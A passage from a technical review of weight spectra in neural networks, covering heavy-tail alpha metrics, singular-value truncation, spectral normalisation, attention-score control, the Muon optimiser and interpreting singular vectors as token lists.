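Values of $\alpha$ below 2 are supposed to indicate overfitting, and high values undertraining. The threshold for "high" varies between sources. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* puts the good range at 2 to 4, whereas *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) extends it to 5 or 6, with an upper limit that can depend on the shape of the matrix.

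The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study of published image models by Martin, Peng and Mahoney. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that several measures, averaged over a network's layers, strongly predicted accuracy without any training or test data. The measures included the size of the weights, the largest eigenvalue, and combinations of these with $\alpha$. The study compared models within the same group, so it does not show that these measures can rank unrelated models.

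*SETOL* (2025) tries to explain why such averages work. It treats each layer as a student learning from a teacher, and approximates the quality of the whole network by combining the layers' separate contributions. The derivation also yields a second test, the ERG condition, which requires the parts of a layer that generalise to concentrate in a low-rank subspace. This test doesn't depend on a fitted $\alpha$, so agreement between it and $\alpha$ would be useful evidence. However, the theory is semi-empirical, and its single-layer approximation leaves out how layers adapt to one another.

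### The dispute over alpha

One objection is that ReLU networks can be rescaled without changing their outputs, which also undermines sharpness as a measure of quality. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) apply this objection to whole layers in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 makes the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$ 100 times larger in the first and 100 times smaller in the second, so a layer's norm cannot indicate its quality. Their claim that averaging over layers does not help is wrong for the logarithm of the spectral norm, because the two changes cancel.

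Scaling a whole layer leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, but scaling its neurons by different factors changes it. If a layer's weights are the $2\times2$ identity matrix, scaling the first neuron by 10 changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 10 and 1. In a large layer, suitable factors can make the tail arbitrarily heavy. As with sharpness, any link between $\alpha$ and quality can therefore hold only for the solutions that ordinary training finds.

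To test this link, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 fully connected networks on handwritten digits. The networks reached 96.8% accuracy, with an average $\alpha$ between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer. The team then reset one layer at a time, either to its weights from before training or to fresh random weights from the same distribution.

| Layer replaced | Accuracy change with its starting weights | Accuracy change with fresh random weights |
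|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 points | −86.9 points |
| 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

The two kinds of replacement gave similar values of $\alpha$, often far above 6, because both sets of weights are random draws from the same distribution. The starting weights gave much higher accuracy only because the other layers had adapted to them during training, which no measure of a single layer's spectrum can detect. The results for the middle layers show that a network can perform well even when $\alpha$ correctly indicates that one of its layers is untrained.

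In larger pretrained models, replacing layers with random weights also showed almost no correlation between the new layer's $\alpha$ and the model's accuracy (0.006 for ResNet34 and −0.036 for a vision transformer). GPT-2 showed no clear relationship. However, these correlations compare random layers with each other, while the original claim is about trained layers.

A more direct test fixed the singular values before training and let only the singular vectors change. Networks with $\alpha$ held at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 all reached about 90% accuracy on the digits, so that level of performance did not require the recommended range. All did worse than networks trained in the ordinary way, so the experiment does not establish whether the best networks need a particular $\alpha$. In a separate experiment, a network's $\alpha$ before training partly predicted its $\alpha$ afterwards. Standard initialisation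 may be one reason so many trained models fall in the recommended range.

The estimate also depends on the cut-off, and the formula returns a number whether or not the tail follows a power law. If the eigenvalues follow an exponential distribution, a cut-off at their mean gives $\alpha\approx2.7$, and one at three times their mean gives 4.8. Both values fall between 2 and 6, although there is no power law. WeightWatcher, the usual software, chooses the cut-off automatically, which makes results easier to reproduce but does not ensure that a power law fits. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that power laws usually describe the eigenvalues poorly.

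Trends can also reverse between groups of models. According to Wilson and colleagues, the total size of the weights correlated with quality in the 2021 study of image models, but a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues found the opposite relationship in language models. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) finds that how well spectral measures predict accuracy depends mainly on whether the models differ in data quality or training settings.

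Wilson and colleagues, who include Mahoney, offer a statistical defence. They start from the Bayesian marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model accounts for its data after averaging over possible weights. For a last layer that fits the training data exactly, they derive a score, the free energy, that depends only on the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. With its one free parameter at the best value, the score is

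$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}$$

plus a constant. For eigenvalues of 45 and 5 the means are 25 and 15, which gives 0.26, while equal eigenvalues give 0. Lower scores should mean better models. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant does not change the score, so it avoids the simplest objection about scale.

Across many published image models, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy was −0.71, and Wilson and colleagues also report strong correlations within groups. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, correlations at least this strong in either direction arise by chance about 17% and 10% of the time, respectively. Like the older measures, the score failed for vision transformers and for models that use dropout before the last layer.

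The score also followed test error closely during training, but for image models this required setting the free parameter using the epoch with the lowest test error. Without that information the correlation was very poor, so the method needed test data for these models.

Among the distributions that Wilson and colleagues fit to trained weights, the theoretically ideal spectrum is the Marchenko–Pastur law. They argue that weights that fit complex data usually cannot have this spectrum, so the best available weights are those whose spectrum is closest to it. Their results support using the shape of a spectrum to compare similar models, but not the idea that a heavier tail is itself better.

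### Why small singular values matter

Outliers can also lie below the random bulk. Staats and colleagues studied BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, and compared each matrix's input singular vectors with the principal directions of the activations entering it. In a feed-forward matrix of BERT, the singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with an activation direction, whereas a random vector's largest overlap would be about 0.12 in 768 dimensions. Overlaps were much lower in the middle of the spectrum, where the singular values looked random.

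Query, key and value matrices had large outlying singular values whose singular vectors overlapped with activation directions, while most attention-output matrices had neither outliers nor overlap. In several feed-forward matrices in Pythia and Llama, the singular vectors with small singular values also overlapped with activation directions. In Pythia, the overlaps for large singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, but those for small singular values appeared much later.

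To test whether these directions matter, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth increased the model's prediction error more than removing some of the middle groups.

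The shape of the matrix helps explain this. The singular values of a random square matrix extend down to zero, so its smallest ones contribute almost nothing. Those of a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns range from 0.5 to 1.5 in suitable units. The smallest is a third of the largest, so setting it to zero removes a direction that the layer was transmitting.

Truncation keeps the largest singular values because this gives the best low-rank approximation of the matrix. But the approximation treats all input directions as equally important, and real activations vary much more along some than others. Removing the piece with singular value $\sigma_k$ and input direction $v_k$ changes the output by an amount with variance

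$$\sigma_k^2 \times (\text{variance of the activations along } v_k).$$

The $k$-th singular direction of a weight matrix $W$ contributes $\sigma_k^2$ times the variance of the input activations along that direction to the total variance of the output $Wx$. With $\sigma_k=0.5$ and an activation variance of 100, the contribution is 25. With $\sigma_k=1.5$ and a variance of 1, it is 2.25. Compression methods should therefore take the activations into account when choosing what to remove.

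The effect of removing small singular values also depends on whether it is done before or after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes/no questions, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. When they fine-tuned first, removing the smallest tenth sharply reduced accuracy. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned before truncating and found small singular values essential, while Sharma and colleagues truncated without fine-tuning and found that some models improved.

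Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores information in the small singular values. Another explanation is that fine-tuning after truncation repairs the damage, and the Pythia results show that small singular values can matter without any fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues also warn that truncation could undo a model's alignment, but the experiments did not measure alignment. The practical lesson is still to truncate before fine-tuning, or to fine-tune again afterwards.

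Even a part of the spectrum that looks entirely random may be necessary. Staats and colleagues trained two small image networks, keeping the first two layers of one at their random starting weights. They then removed singular values making up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50% in the fully trained network and from 46% to chance in the one with random layers, because its later layers had learned to rely on the details of the random ones.

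### Removing outliers and reshaping the spectrum

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) counts outlying singular values in the attention matrices of 11 language models. It estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value, uses that estimate to locate the edge of the bulk, and counts every singular value above the edge as an outlier. In LLaMA-2-7B, 37% of the singular values of the average query matrix were outliers.

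Most of these are probably not real outliers. If the edge follows the standard formula, this way of estimating the noise sets the edge too low, and about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would exceed it. The same problem affects the finding that value matrices have far fewer outliers in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. The average count was 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B and 219 in LLaMA-3-8B. But sharing also shrinks the value matrix from 4,096 rows to 1,024, and random matrices of these shapes would have counts of about 1,290 and 140.

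The removal experiments show that the upper part of the spectrum is essential. Setting all the supposed outliers in Mistral-7B to zero, about a third of its attention singular values, reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. As a control, Dewage and colleagues removed an equal number of smaller singular values from LLaMA-2-7B, and its score fell from 45.8% to 32.9%. However, the control used a different model, and removing large singular values necessarily changes a matrix more than removing the same number of small ones.

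In LLaMA-3-8B, removing about a fifth of the singular values from the value matrices alone (7,013 values, all below the threshold) reduced the MMLU score from 66.0% to 25.4%. These matrices have four times as many columns as rows, so even their small singular values need not be close to zero.

Instead of deleting parts of the spectrum, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, stretched or compressed it. They changed the singular values of the feed-forward matrices in five Llama and Qwen models according to

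$$\sigma_k' = g\left(\frac{\sigma_k}{g}\right)^{1+s},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the singular values. A negative $s$ makes the spectrum more even. At $s=-0.15$, a singular value ten times the mean becomes about seven times the mean, and one at a tenth of the mean rises to 0.14 times the mean. The singular vectors stay the same.

Large positive values of $s$ tended to reduce performance on language and deduction, but some negative values helped on particular tasks. The most striking gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models had to answer without showing their reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 32.4% to 55.1% on this set at $s=-0.15$. On MATH, a harder set, the same model did best at $s=+0.10$ and gained only 1.6 points. No change to the spectrum helped when the model could reason step by step on MATH.

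Luan and colleagues chose the best of nine settings using the same test questions on which they reported the gains, so the small gains may be due to chance. A gain of 23 points on 1,319 questions is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from a change in how the model answers, such as writing out steps despite the instruction not to, rather than from better mathematical ability.

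## Methods that control singular values during training

Developers can control singular values while a model trains, instead of editing its spectrum afterward. Some methods rescale the weights, and others reshape the updates. The evidence that these methods keep training stable is largely separate from the evidence that they make it faster.

### Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm

Spectral normalisation comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient with respect to the image, and this gradient is useless if the discriminator becomes extremely steep or completely flat. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) limits the steepness by replacing every weight matrix $W$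 of the discriminator with $W/\|W\|_2$. Each layer then has a spectral norm of 1, so by the product bound the whole discriminator has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

Power iteration adds little computation. The weights change so little between training steps that one iteration, starting from the previous step's vector, is enough. In the experiments, the true norms stayed between about 1 and 1.05. Training on CIFAR-10 took 10 to 20% longer than with weight normalisation, an older method that fixes the length of each row of $W$.

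Weight normalisation fixes the sum of the squared singular values, which encourages a layer to concentrate that sum in one singular value. If four squared singular values must sum to 4, a matrix with equal singular values preserves the length of every input, while a rank-one matrix doubles the length of inputs in one direction. Spectral normalisation, introduced by Miyato and colleagues, limits only the largest singular value and leaves the others free. They found that the singular values of most discriminator layers were more evenly spread with spectral normalisation than with weight normalisation.

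"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" compares methods by inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied the generated images are. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation scored 7.42, weight normalisation 6.84, and a penalty that pushes all singular values towards one 7.40. On STL-10, a more varied set of images, the penalty did better than spectral normalisation for the same number of steps (8.56 against 8.28). Spectral normalisation had a clearer advantage in stability. It worked at high learning rates where some competing methods failed, and on ImageNet it kept improving after the penalty method had levelled off. Without any normalisation, training on ImageNet collapsed at the start.

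The method is also useful where sensitivity to the input matters. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) reports that it improves test accuracy when networks are trained on deliberately perturbed inputs. It is also used for certified robustness, which Luo surveys. If a classifier has Lipschitz constant $L$ and its top score exceeds the next by $m$, no input change smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can alter the prediction. With $m=2$ and $L=1$, that distance is 1.41.

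Fixing each layer's spectral norm at 1 can weaken signals in deep networks. A random square matrix multiplies a typical vector's length by only half the matrix's spectral norm, so ten normalised random layers in a row shrink a typical signal to about a thousandth of its length. Networks that need large outputs or strong attention scores may be unable to produce them.

### When attention scores explode

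Layer normalisation limits the length of the token vectors that enter an attention head, so the scores can grow without limit only if the QK matrix does:

$$\left|x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right| \le \|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|\,\|W_Q^\top W_K\|_2.$$

Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's receives about 22,000 times the weight. Large scores that develop during training can therefore cause entropy collapse, which Giorlandino and Goldt studied at initialisation.

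Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, proved a lower bound on the entropy of the attention weights over $T$ tokens:

$$\ln(1+m) + \frac{a\,m}{1+m}, \qquad a = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{T-1}}, \quad m = (T-1)\,e^{-a}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the product of the spectral norms of the QK matrix and $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors. With 1,024 tokens, the largest possible entropy is 6.93. The bound guarantees an entropy of at least 6.43 at $\sigma=5$ and 0.49 at $\sigma=10$, but the guaranteed minimum is close to zero at $\sigma=20$.

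Some inputs attain the bound, but it does little to predict when collapse will happen in practice. If each token is a 1,024-dimensional vector of length 32, the norm of $XX^\top$ is at least 1,024. After the usual division of the scores by 8, a QK matrix with a spectral norm of only 0.1 gives $\sigma\ge12.8$, where the guaranteed minimum entropy is at most 0.04. The bound is probably too weak to be useful for many healthy networks.

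Zhai and colleagues multiplied all the attention scores of an image transformer by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, attention entropy dropped to near zero, the sharpness exceeded the stability limit and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the sharpness stayed below the limit and the network recovered, though with lower accuracy. This suggests that large scores cause instability by raising the sharpness, but Zhai and colleagues say it is unclear whether entropy collapse is itself a cause.

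Their remedy, σReparam, adds a learned scale $\gamma$ to spectral normalisation:

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\|W\|_2}\,W.$$

The network can still represent every function it could before, but one number now controls each matrix's spectral norm. σReparam adds two matrix-vector products per matrix during training and nothing afterwards. In a grid of eight hyperparameter settings for the image transformer, seven diverged with the standard design. All eight converged with σReparam, with an average accuracy of 81.4%, even though Zhai and colleagues had also removed layer normalisation. Under the same training recipe, accuracy was 81.9% with the scale $\gamma$ and 69.8% with plain spectral normalisation, which omits it.

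σReparam did not solve every case. For translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, two of three DeepNorm runs diverged without it and none with it. But the successful DeepNorm run scored 29.2 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with an average of 28.0 for σReparam. With ordinary post-LN at the same depth, all runs failed with or without it.

Another remedy is QK-norm, which rescales each query and key vector to a fixed length before computing the attention score. If both vectors have length $\sqrt{d}$, the score $q\cdot k/\sqrt{d}$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 11.3 for heads of 128 dimensions. A learned scale can raise this limit.

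*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a language model with 1.04 trillion parameters that cannot use QK-norm because its attention never computes the full keys when generating text. Its developers instead use QK-Clip, which rescales the query and key weights after each training step. If a head's largest attention score $S$ in that step exceeds a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$ each. With $\tau=100$ and $S=400$, it halves both, so the same inputs would now give a score of 100. Where heads share part of the key, QK-Clip leaves the weights for that part unchanged and multiplies the matching query weights by $\tau/S$.

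In a trial run with 53 billion parameters and no clipping, the largest score soon passed 1,000. In the full run, clipping held it at 100 until it began to fall by itself after about 30% of training. Clipping was applied to only 12.7% of heads, all within the first 70,000 steps, and the loss never spiked during the 15.5 trillion tokens of training. There was no unclipped run at full scale, so the smooth loss may have other causes as well. In a smaller pair of runs with $\tau=30$, clipping had a negligible effect on the loss, which is good evidence that it does little harm.

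### The spectral condition

How large should a layer's spectral norm be? In 2023 Greg Yang, James Simon and Jeremy Bernstein answered this for networks of growing width, in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*. Consider a layer $h = Wx$ with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs. If the components of $x$ and $h$ are all of order 1, their lengths are about $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ and $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$. For the layer to turn one length into the other, and for an update $\Delta W$ to change $h$ by a comparable amount, both matrices need spectral norms of order

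$$\|W\|_2 \sim \|\Delta W\|_2 \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}.$$

This argument works only if each matrix stretches the relevant vectors by nearly its full spectral norm. Updates do, because the gradient from one example is a rank-one matrix $g x^\top$, whose only input direction is $x$ itself. Initial weights meet the condition less closely, since a random square matrix stretches a typical vector by only half its spectral norm, but constant factors do not affect the scaling.

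As the network gets wider, updates smaller than this change the hidden activations less and less, and training approaches the fixed-kernel regime. Larger updates make the activations grow without bound.

The condition also shows how to adjust a learning rate for a different width. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient is close to rank one, the update to an $n\times n$ matrix has a spectral norm of about $\eta n$. The condition requires this norm to stay constant, so $\eta$ must be proportional to $1/n$. A rate of 0.004 that works at width 1,024 becomes 0.001 at width 4,096. Developers can therefore tune the rate on a narrow model and calculate it for a wider one. Changes in depth, batch size or length of training need separate rules.

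### Muon

Muon is an optimiser that sets the singular values of each update directly. A gradient matrix usually has a few large singular values, so ordinary updates move the weights mostly along a few directions. Muon makes all the singular values approximately equal. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) gives the procedure for a weight matrix:

1. Average the recent gradients into a momentum matrix $M$.
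2. Divide $M$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Call the result $X$.
3. Repeat five times: $X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$.
4. Multiply $X$ by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

The third step is a Newton–Schulz iteration. If $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the SVD, the target is $UV^\top$, the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix to $M$, which has the same singular vectors but singular values of 1. The iteration approaches it using only matrix multiplication, which is fast on GPUs. Multiplying the current matrix $X$ by $XX^\top$ keeps the singular vectors and cubes the singular values, so each pass changes a singular value $s$ to $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$.

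Take the matrix from the first section as the momentum:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.89 & -0.45\\ 0.45 & 0.89\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 6.71 and 2.24 and its Frobenius norm is 7.07.

| Iterations | First singular value | Second singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
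| 4 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

The singular values keep moving between about 0.68 and 1.13 instead of converging to 1, because these coefficients give up accuracy to raise small values quickly. Even so, five passes can multiply a small value by at most $3.4445^5 \approx 485$, so one that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) examines this limitation in larger models.

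Muon can also be interpreted as steepest descent, because among all updates with a spectral norm of 1, $UV^\top$ gives the largest decrease in a linear approximation of the loss. In the example, that decrease is $6.71+2.24=8.94$ times the learning rate, compared with 7.45 times for $M$ scaled to the same spectral norm.

AdamW still handles the embeddings, normalisation parameters and biases, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains. Many implementations rescale Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's. *Kimi K2* multiplies $UV^\top$ by $0.2\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$ for an $n\times m$ matrix. This makes AdamW's learning rates easy to reuse in the same model, but the update's spectral norm then grows with width. The table shows what the spectral condition requires under this scaling for square hidden matrices.

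| Update | Spectral norm at width $n$ | Learning rate when width quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, with a nearly rank-one gradient | $\eta n$ | Divide by 4 |
| Muon, unscaled | $\eta$ | Keep |
| Muon, matched to AdamW | $0.2\,\eta\sqrt{n}$ | Divide by 2 |

### The cost of orthogonalising

For an $n\times n$ matrix, Muon's five iterations take about $30n^3$ operations. Training the same matrix takes about $6n^2$ operations per token, so with a batch of $B$ tokens, Muon increases the computation by a fraction $5n/B$. For $n = 4{,}096$ and a batch of 4 million tokens, the increase is about 0.5%.

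The overhead can be much higher in practice because large models split each matrix across many GPUs, while Newton–Schulz needs the whole matrix. Processing the pieces separately gives a different update. If two GPUs each held one row of $M$, each would scale its row to length 1, and the combined matrix would have singular values of 1.27 and 0.61. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a training system that gathers each matrix on one GPU, orthogonalises it and sends the pieces back while the next matrix is being transferred. This roughly halved the time per optimiser step. *DMuon* (2026) addresses the same problem and aims for an overhead close to Adam's.

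Splitting a weight matrix can also be deliberate. Kimi (2026) trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 with Per-Head Muon, which optimises each attention head independently, so a head with small gradients gets an update as large as any other head's.

### How much faster Muon is

The best-known estimate of Muon's efficiency is that it needs about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss. This estimate comes from the 2025 report on Moonlight, an earlier model by the developers of Kimi K2. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* cites the figure from that report, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* takes a similar figure from earlier work, so these later mentions are not new evidence.

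Muon's speed advantage shrinks when the optimisers it is compared with are tuned more carefully. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared ten optimisers in 2025, tuning each one separately. Optimisers that treat weights as matrices, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, little of the advantage would remain at the scale of Kimi K2, but no comparison with equally careful tuning has been published at that scale.

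Other evidence supports a real but uncertain gain from Muon. In repeated runs on small language models, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) found that Muon lowered the average loss and that its benefit mostly added to those of other design changes. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that Muon and its variants are significantly overrepresented, relative to AdamW, among the most capable language models with a publicly known optimiser. This shows that developers have confidence in Muon, but it does not measure how much Muon speeds up training. Kimi reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but K2 already used Muon, and the figure covers changes to the architecture, data and training recipe together.

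Variants of Muon have so far brought smaller improvements. In *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, Du and Su (2026) argue that Muon ignores how strongly the layer's inputs vary in different directions. Correcting for this reduced the number of training steps by 6% and the training time by about 4% in a small GPT-2 experiment.

This does not make Muon more stable. *Kimi K2* reports that attention scores explode more often with Muon than with AdamW. The suggested explanation is that Muon's updates, which have many equally strong directions, may be more likely to line up with the weights' existing singular vectors and enlarge the corresponding singular values. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so growth in both compounds. Moonlight's weights had higher spectral entropy with Muon than with Adam, which is consistent with updates that have many equally strong directions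 but does not test whether those updates line up with the weights' singular vectors.

Muon's speed gain also seems to have a separate source. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon helped less on the query and key matrices than on the value, output and feed-forward matrices. The paper also measured the largest attention scores and ruled out exploding scores as the reason, at least for that model size and with normalisation inside attention.

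### Bounding the weights

Muon limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still add up to large weights. Weight decay limits the spectral norm of the weights themselves. Suppose each step changes the weights to $(1-\eta\lambda)W - \eta O$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength and the update $O$ has a spectral norm of at most $c$. When $\|W\|_2 = c/\lambda$, the decay reduces the norm by $\eta c$, which is the most the update can add. A norm that starts below $c/\lambda$ therefore never exceeds it.

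With $\lambda=0.1$ and unscaled Muon, the limit on singular values is about 10. With the AdamW-matched scaling, it is about 170 for a matrix whose longer side is 7,168, the width of Kimi K2. Query and key matrices with singular values that large could produce very large attention scores, so weight decay alone may not prevent the scores from exploding.

In 2025, Laker Newhouse and colleagues tested stricter limits by constraining the singular values of every weight matrix throughout training. Their transformers trained without layer normalisation, QK-norm or caps on the scores, so the constraints can replace other stabilising measures. Guaranteeing low sensitivity was much harder. A 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model raised the bound to $10^{264}$, which is useless as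 a guarantee, although the true Lipschitz constant could be far smaller.

### Copying the spectra of trained models

If training always produces similar spectra, initializing the weights with those spectra might save time. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, examined 11 GPT-2-style models in several languages. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, the Frobenius norm rose with depth, and the effective rank dropped in the last few layers. They then trained a 24-layer model on 6 billion tokens from several initializations.

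| Initial weights | Validation perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard random | 21.68 |
| Copied from a Chinese GPT-2 model | 21.68 |
| Random, with trained-like sizes per layer | 22.06 |
| The same, with a reshaped spectrum | 22.24 |
| Reshaped spectrum, with more realistic sizes | 21.93 |

None of the imitations beat the standard method. Each run used only one random seed, so the small differences between them may be noise. The comparison was also unlikely to show an improvement, because even using all the trained weights except the token embeddings did not improve validation perplexity.

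The reshaping may not have copied the trained models' spectra accurately. It multiplied the $i$-th of $n$ singular values by $e^{-5(1-z)i/n}$, where $z$ runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. This concentrates the spectrum most in the early layers and leaves the last layer unchanged, whereas the trained models' spectra became more concentrated in the final layers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this formula than against the general idea of copying trained spectra. But any method that copies only singular values leaves the singular vectors random, and those determine which inputs a layer responds to and what it outputs.

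## Reading a language model through the singular vectors of its weights

A language model uses an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to turn its residual stream into a prediction. The matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the stream's final, normalised vector by $W_U$ gives each token a logit, the score that determines its probability. Attention heads and feed-forward layers write into the same stream, so researchers can also multiply $W_U$ by a singular vector of a head's or layer's weights and read the result as a list of words.

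### From a singular vector to a list of words

The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the SVD of a matrix that writes to the stream, such as a head's OV matrix, and choose one piece $\sigma u v^\top$.
2. Compute $W_U u$, which gives one number per token.
3. Sort the tokens by this number and read both ends of the list.

The highest- and lowest-scoring tokens both matter because the piece writes along $u$ for some inputs and along $-u$ for others. The top output direction of the matrix $W$ from the first section is $(0.32, 0.95)$. If the rows of $W_U$ were $(0,1)$ for "fire", $(0,-1)$ for "ice" and $(1,0)$ for "table", the three tokens would score 0.95, −0.95 and 0.32, so the piece would raise "fire" and lower "ice" for some inputs and do the reverse for others. For matrices that read from the stream, applying the same procedure to the input direction $v$ suggests what the piece responds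 to.

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied this method to GPT-2 and judged 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks to be highly interpretable. In one head of block 22, separate vectors corresponded to words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The method worked much worse on QK matrices. The first singular vector was usually less interpretable and corresponded only to the most common or the rarest tokens. Brown reports that the top direction was also less interpretable in image classifiers, where it tended to represent textures shared by many classes.

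Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from each feed-forward input matrix of GPT-2 medium, and accepted a direction if about 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share they accepted rose with depth. They then used GPT-3 to label directions in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check its answers. This method accepted a similar share, but it tended to produce themes that the tokens didn't support. In the hand labels, directions with smaller singular values were harder to interpret, but GPT-3's labels did not reproduce this pattern. Millidge and Black saw no themes in token lists from random matrices, but they made that comparison only by eye.

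### Comparing the lists with chance

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, replaced human judgement with an automatic score. They looked up each of the top $k$ tokens in a separate set of pretrained word embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The average includes each token paired with itself, so even unrelated tokens score about $1/k$. As a control, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and repeated the procedure. The table gives the mean scores for Pythia 125M, a small language model.

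| Vectors | Real weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| OV matrix, left singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0698 |
| OV matrix, right singular vectors | 0.1164 | 0.0695 |
| Feed-forward input, singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0689 |
| Feed-forward input, single neurons | 0.0864 | 0.0689 |
| Feed-forward output, singular vectors | 0.0728 | 0.0691 |
| Feed-forward output, single neurons | 0.0796 | 0.0688 |

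Only the right singular vectors of the OV matrices, apparently the directions the heads write, scored clearly above chance. Even among these, most vectors scored no better than the control, and a minority with very high scores raised the average. In the feed-forward layers, the weights of single neurons exceeded the control's score by about three times as much as the singular vectors did. At least for this model and this score, this contradicts Millidge and Black's view that singular directions are easier to interpret than neurons.

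The two studies are not directly comparable. Millidge and Black's highest figures come from the largest singular values in the later blocks of a bigger model, and the automatic score sometimes misses grammatical themes that a person would notice. But model size alone probably does not explain the difference, because Belrose and colleagues got poor results in preliminary experiments on larger models.

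Comparing methods also requires the control. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns a linear map from each layer's stream to the form the last layer uses. It raised the score of the left OV vectors from 0.0745 to 0.1240, but also raised the score of their shuffled counterparts from 0.0698 to 0.1164. Almost all of the apparent improvement was therefore unrelated to what the model had learned.

### Whether a list predicts an effect

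A coherent token list can be a poor guide to what a direction does, because later layers also process the matrix's output. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this on the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B. They added twice the output direction $u$ to the stream, measured how every logit changed on up to eight short texts, and compared the ranking of these changes with the ranking in the list.

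| Layers | Rank correlation, feed-forward | Rank correlation, attention |
|---|---|---|
| First six | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 18 to 24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Last (25) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

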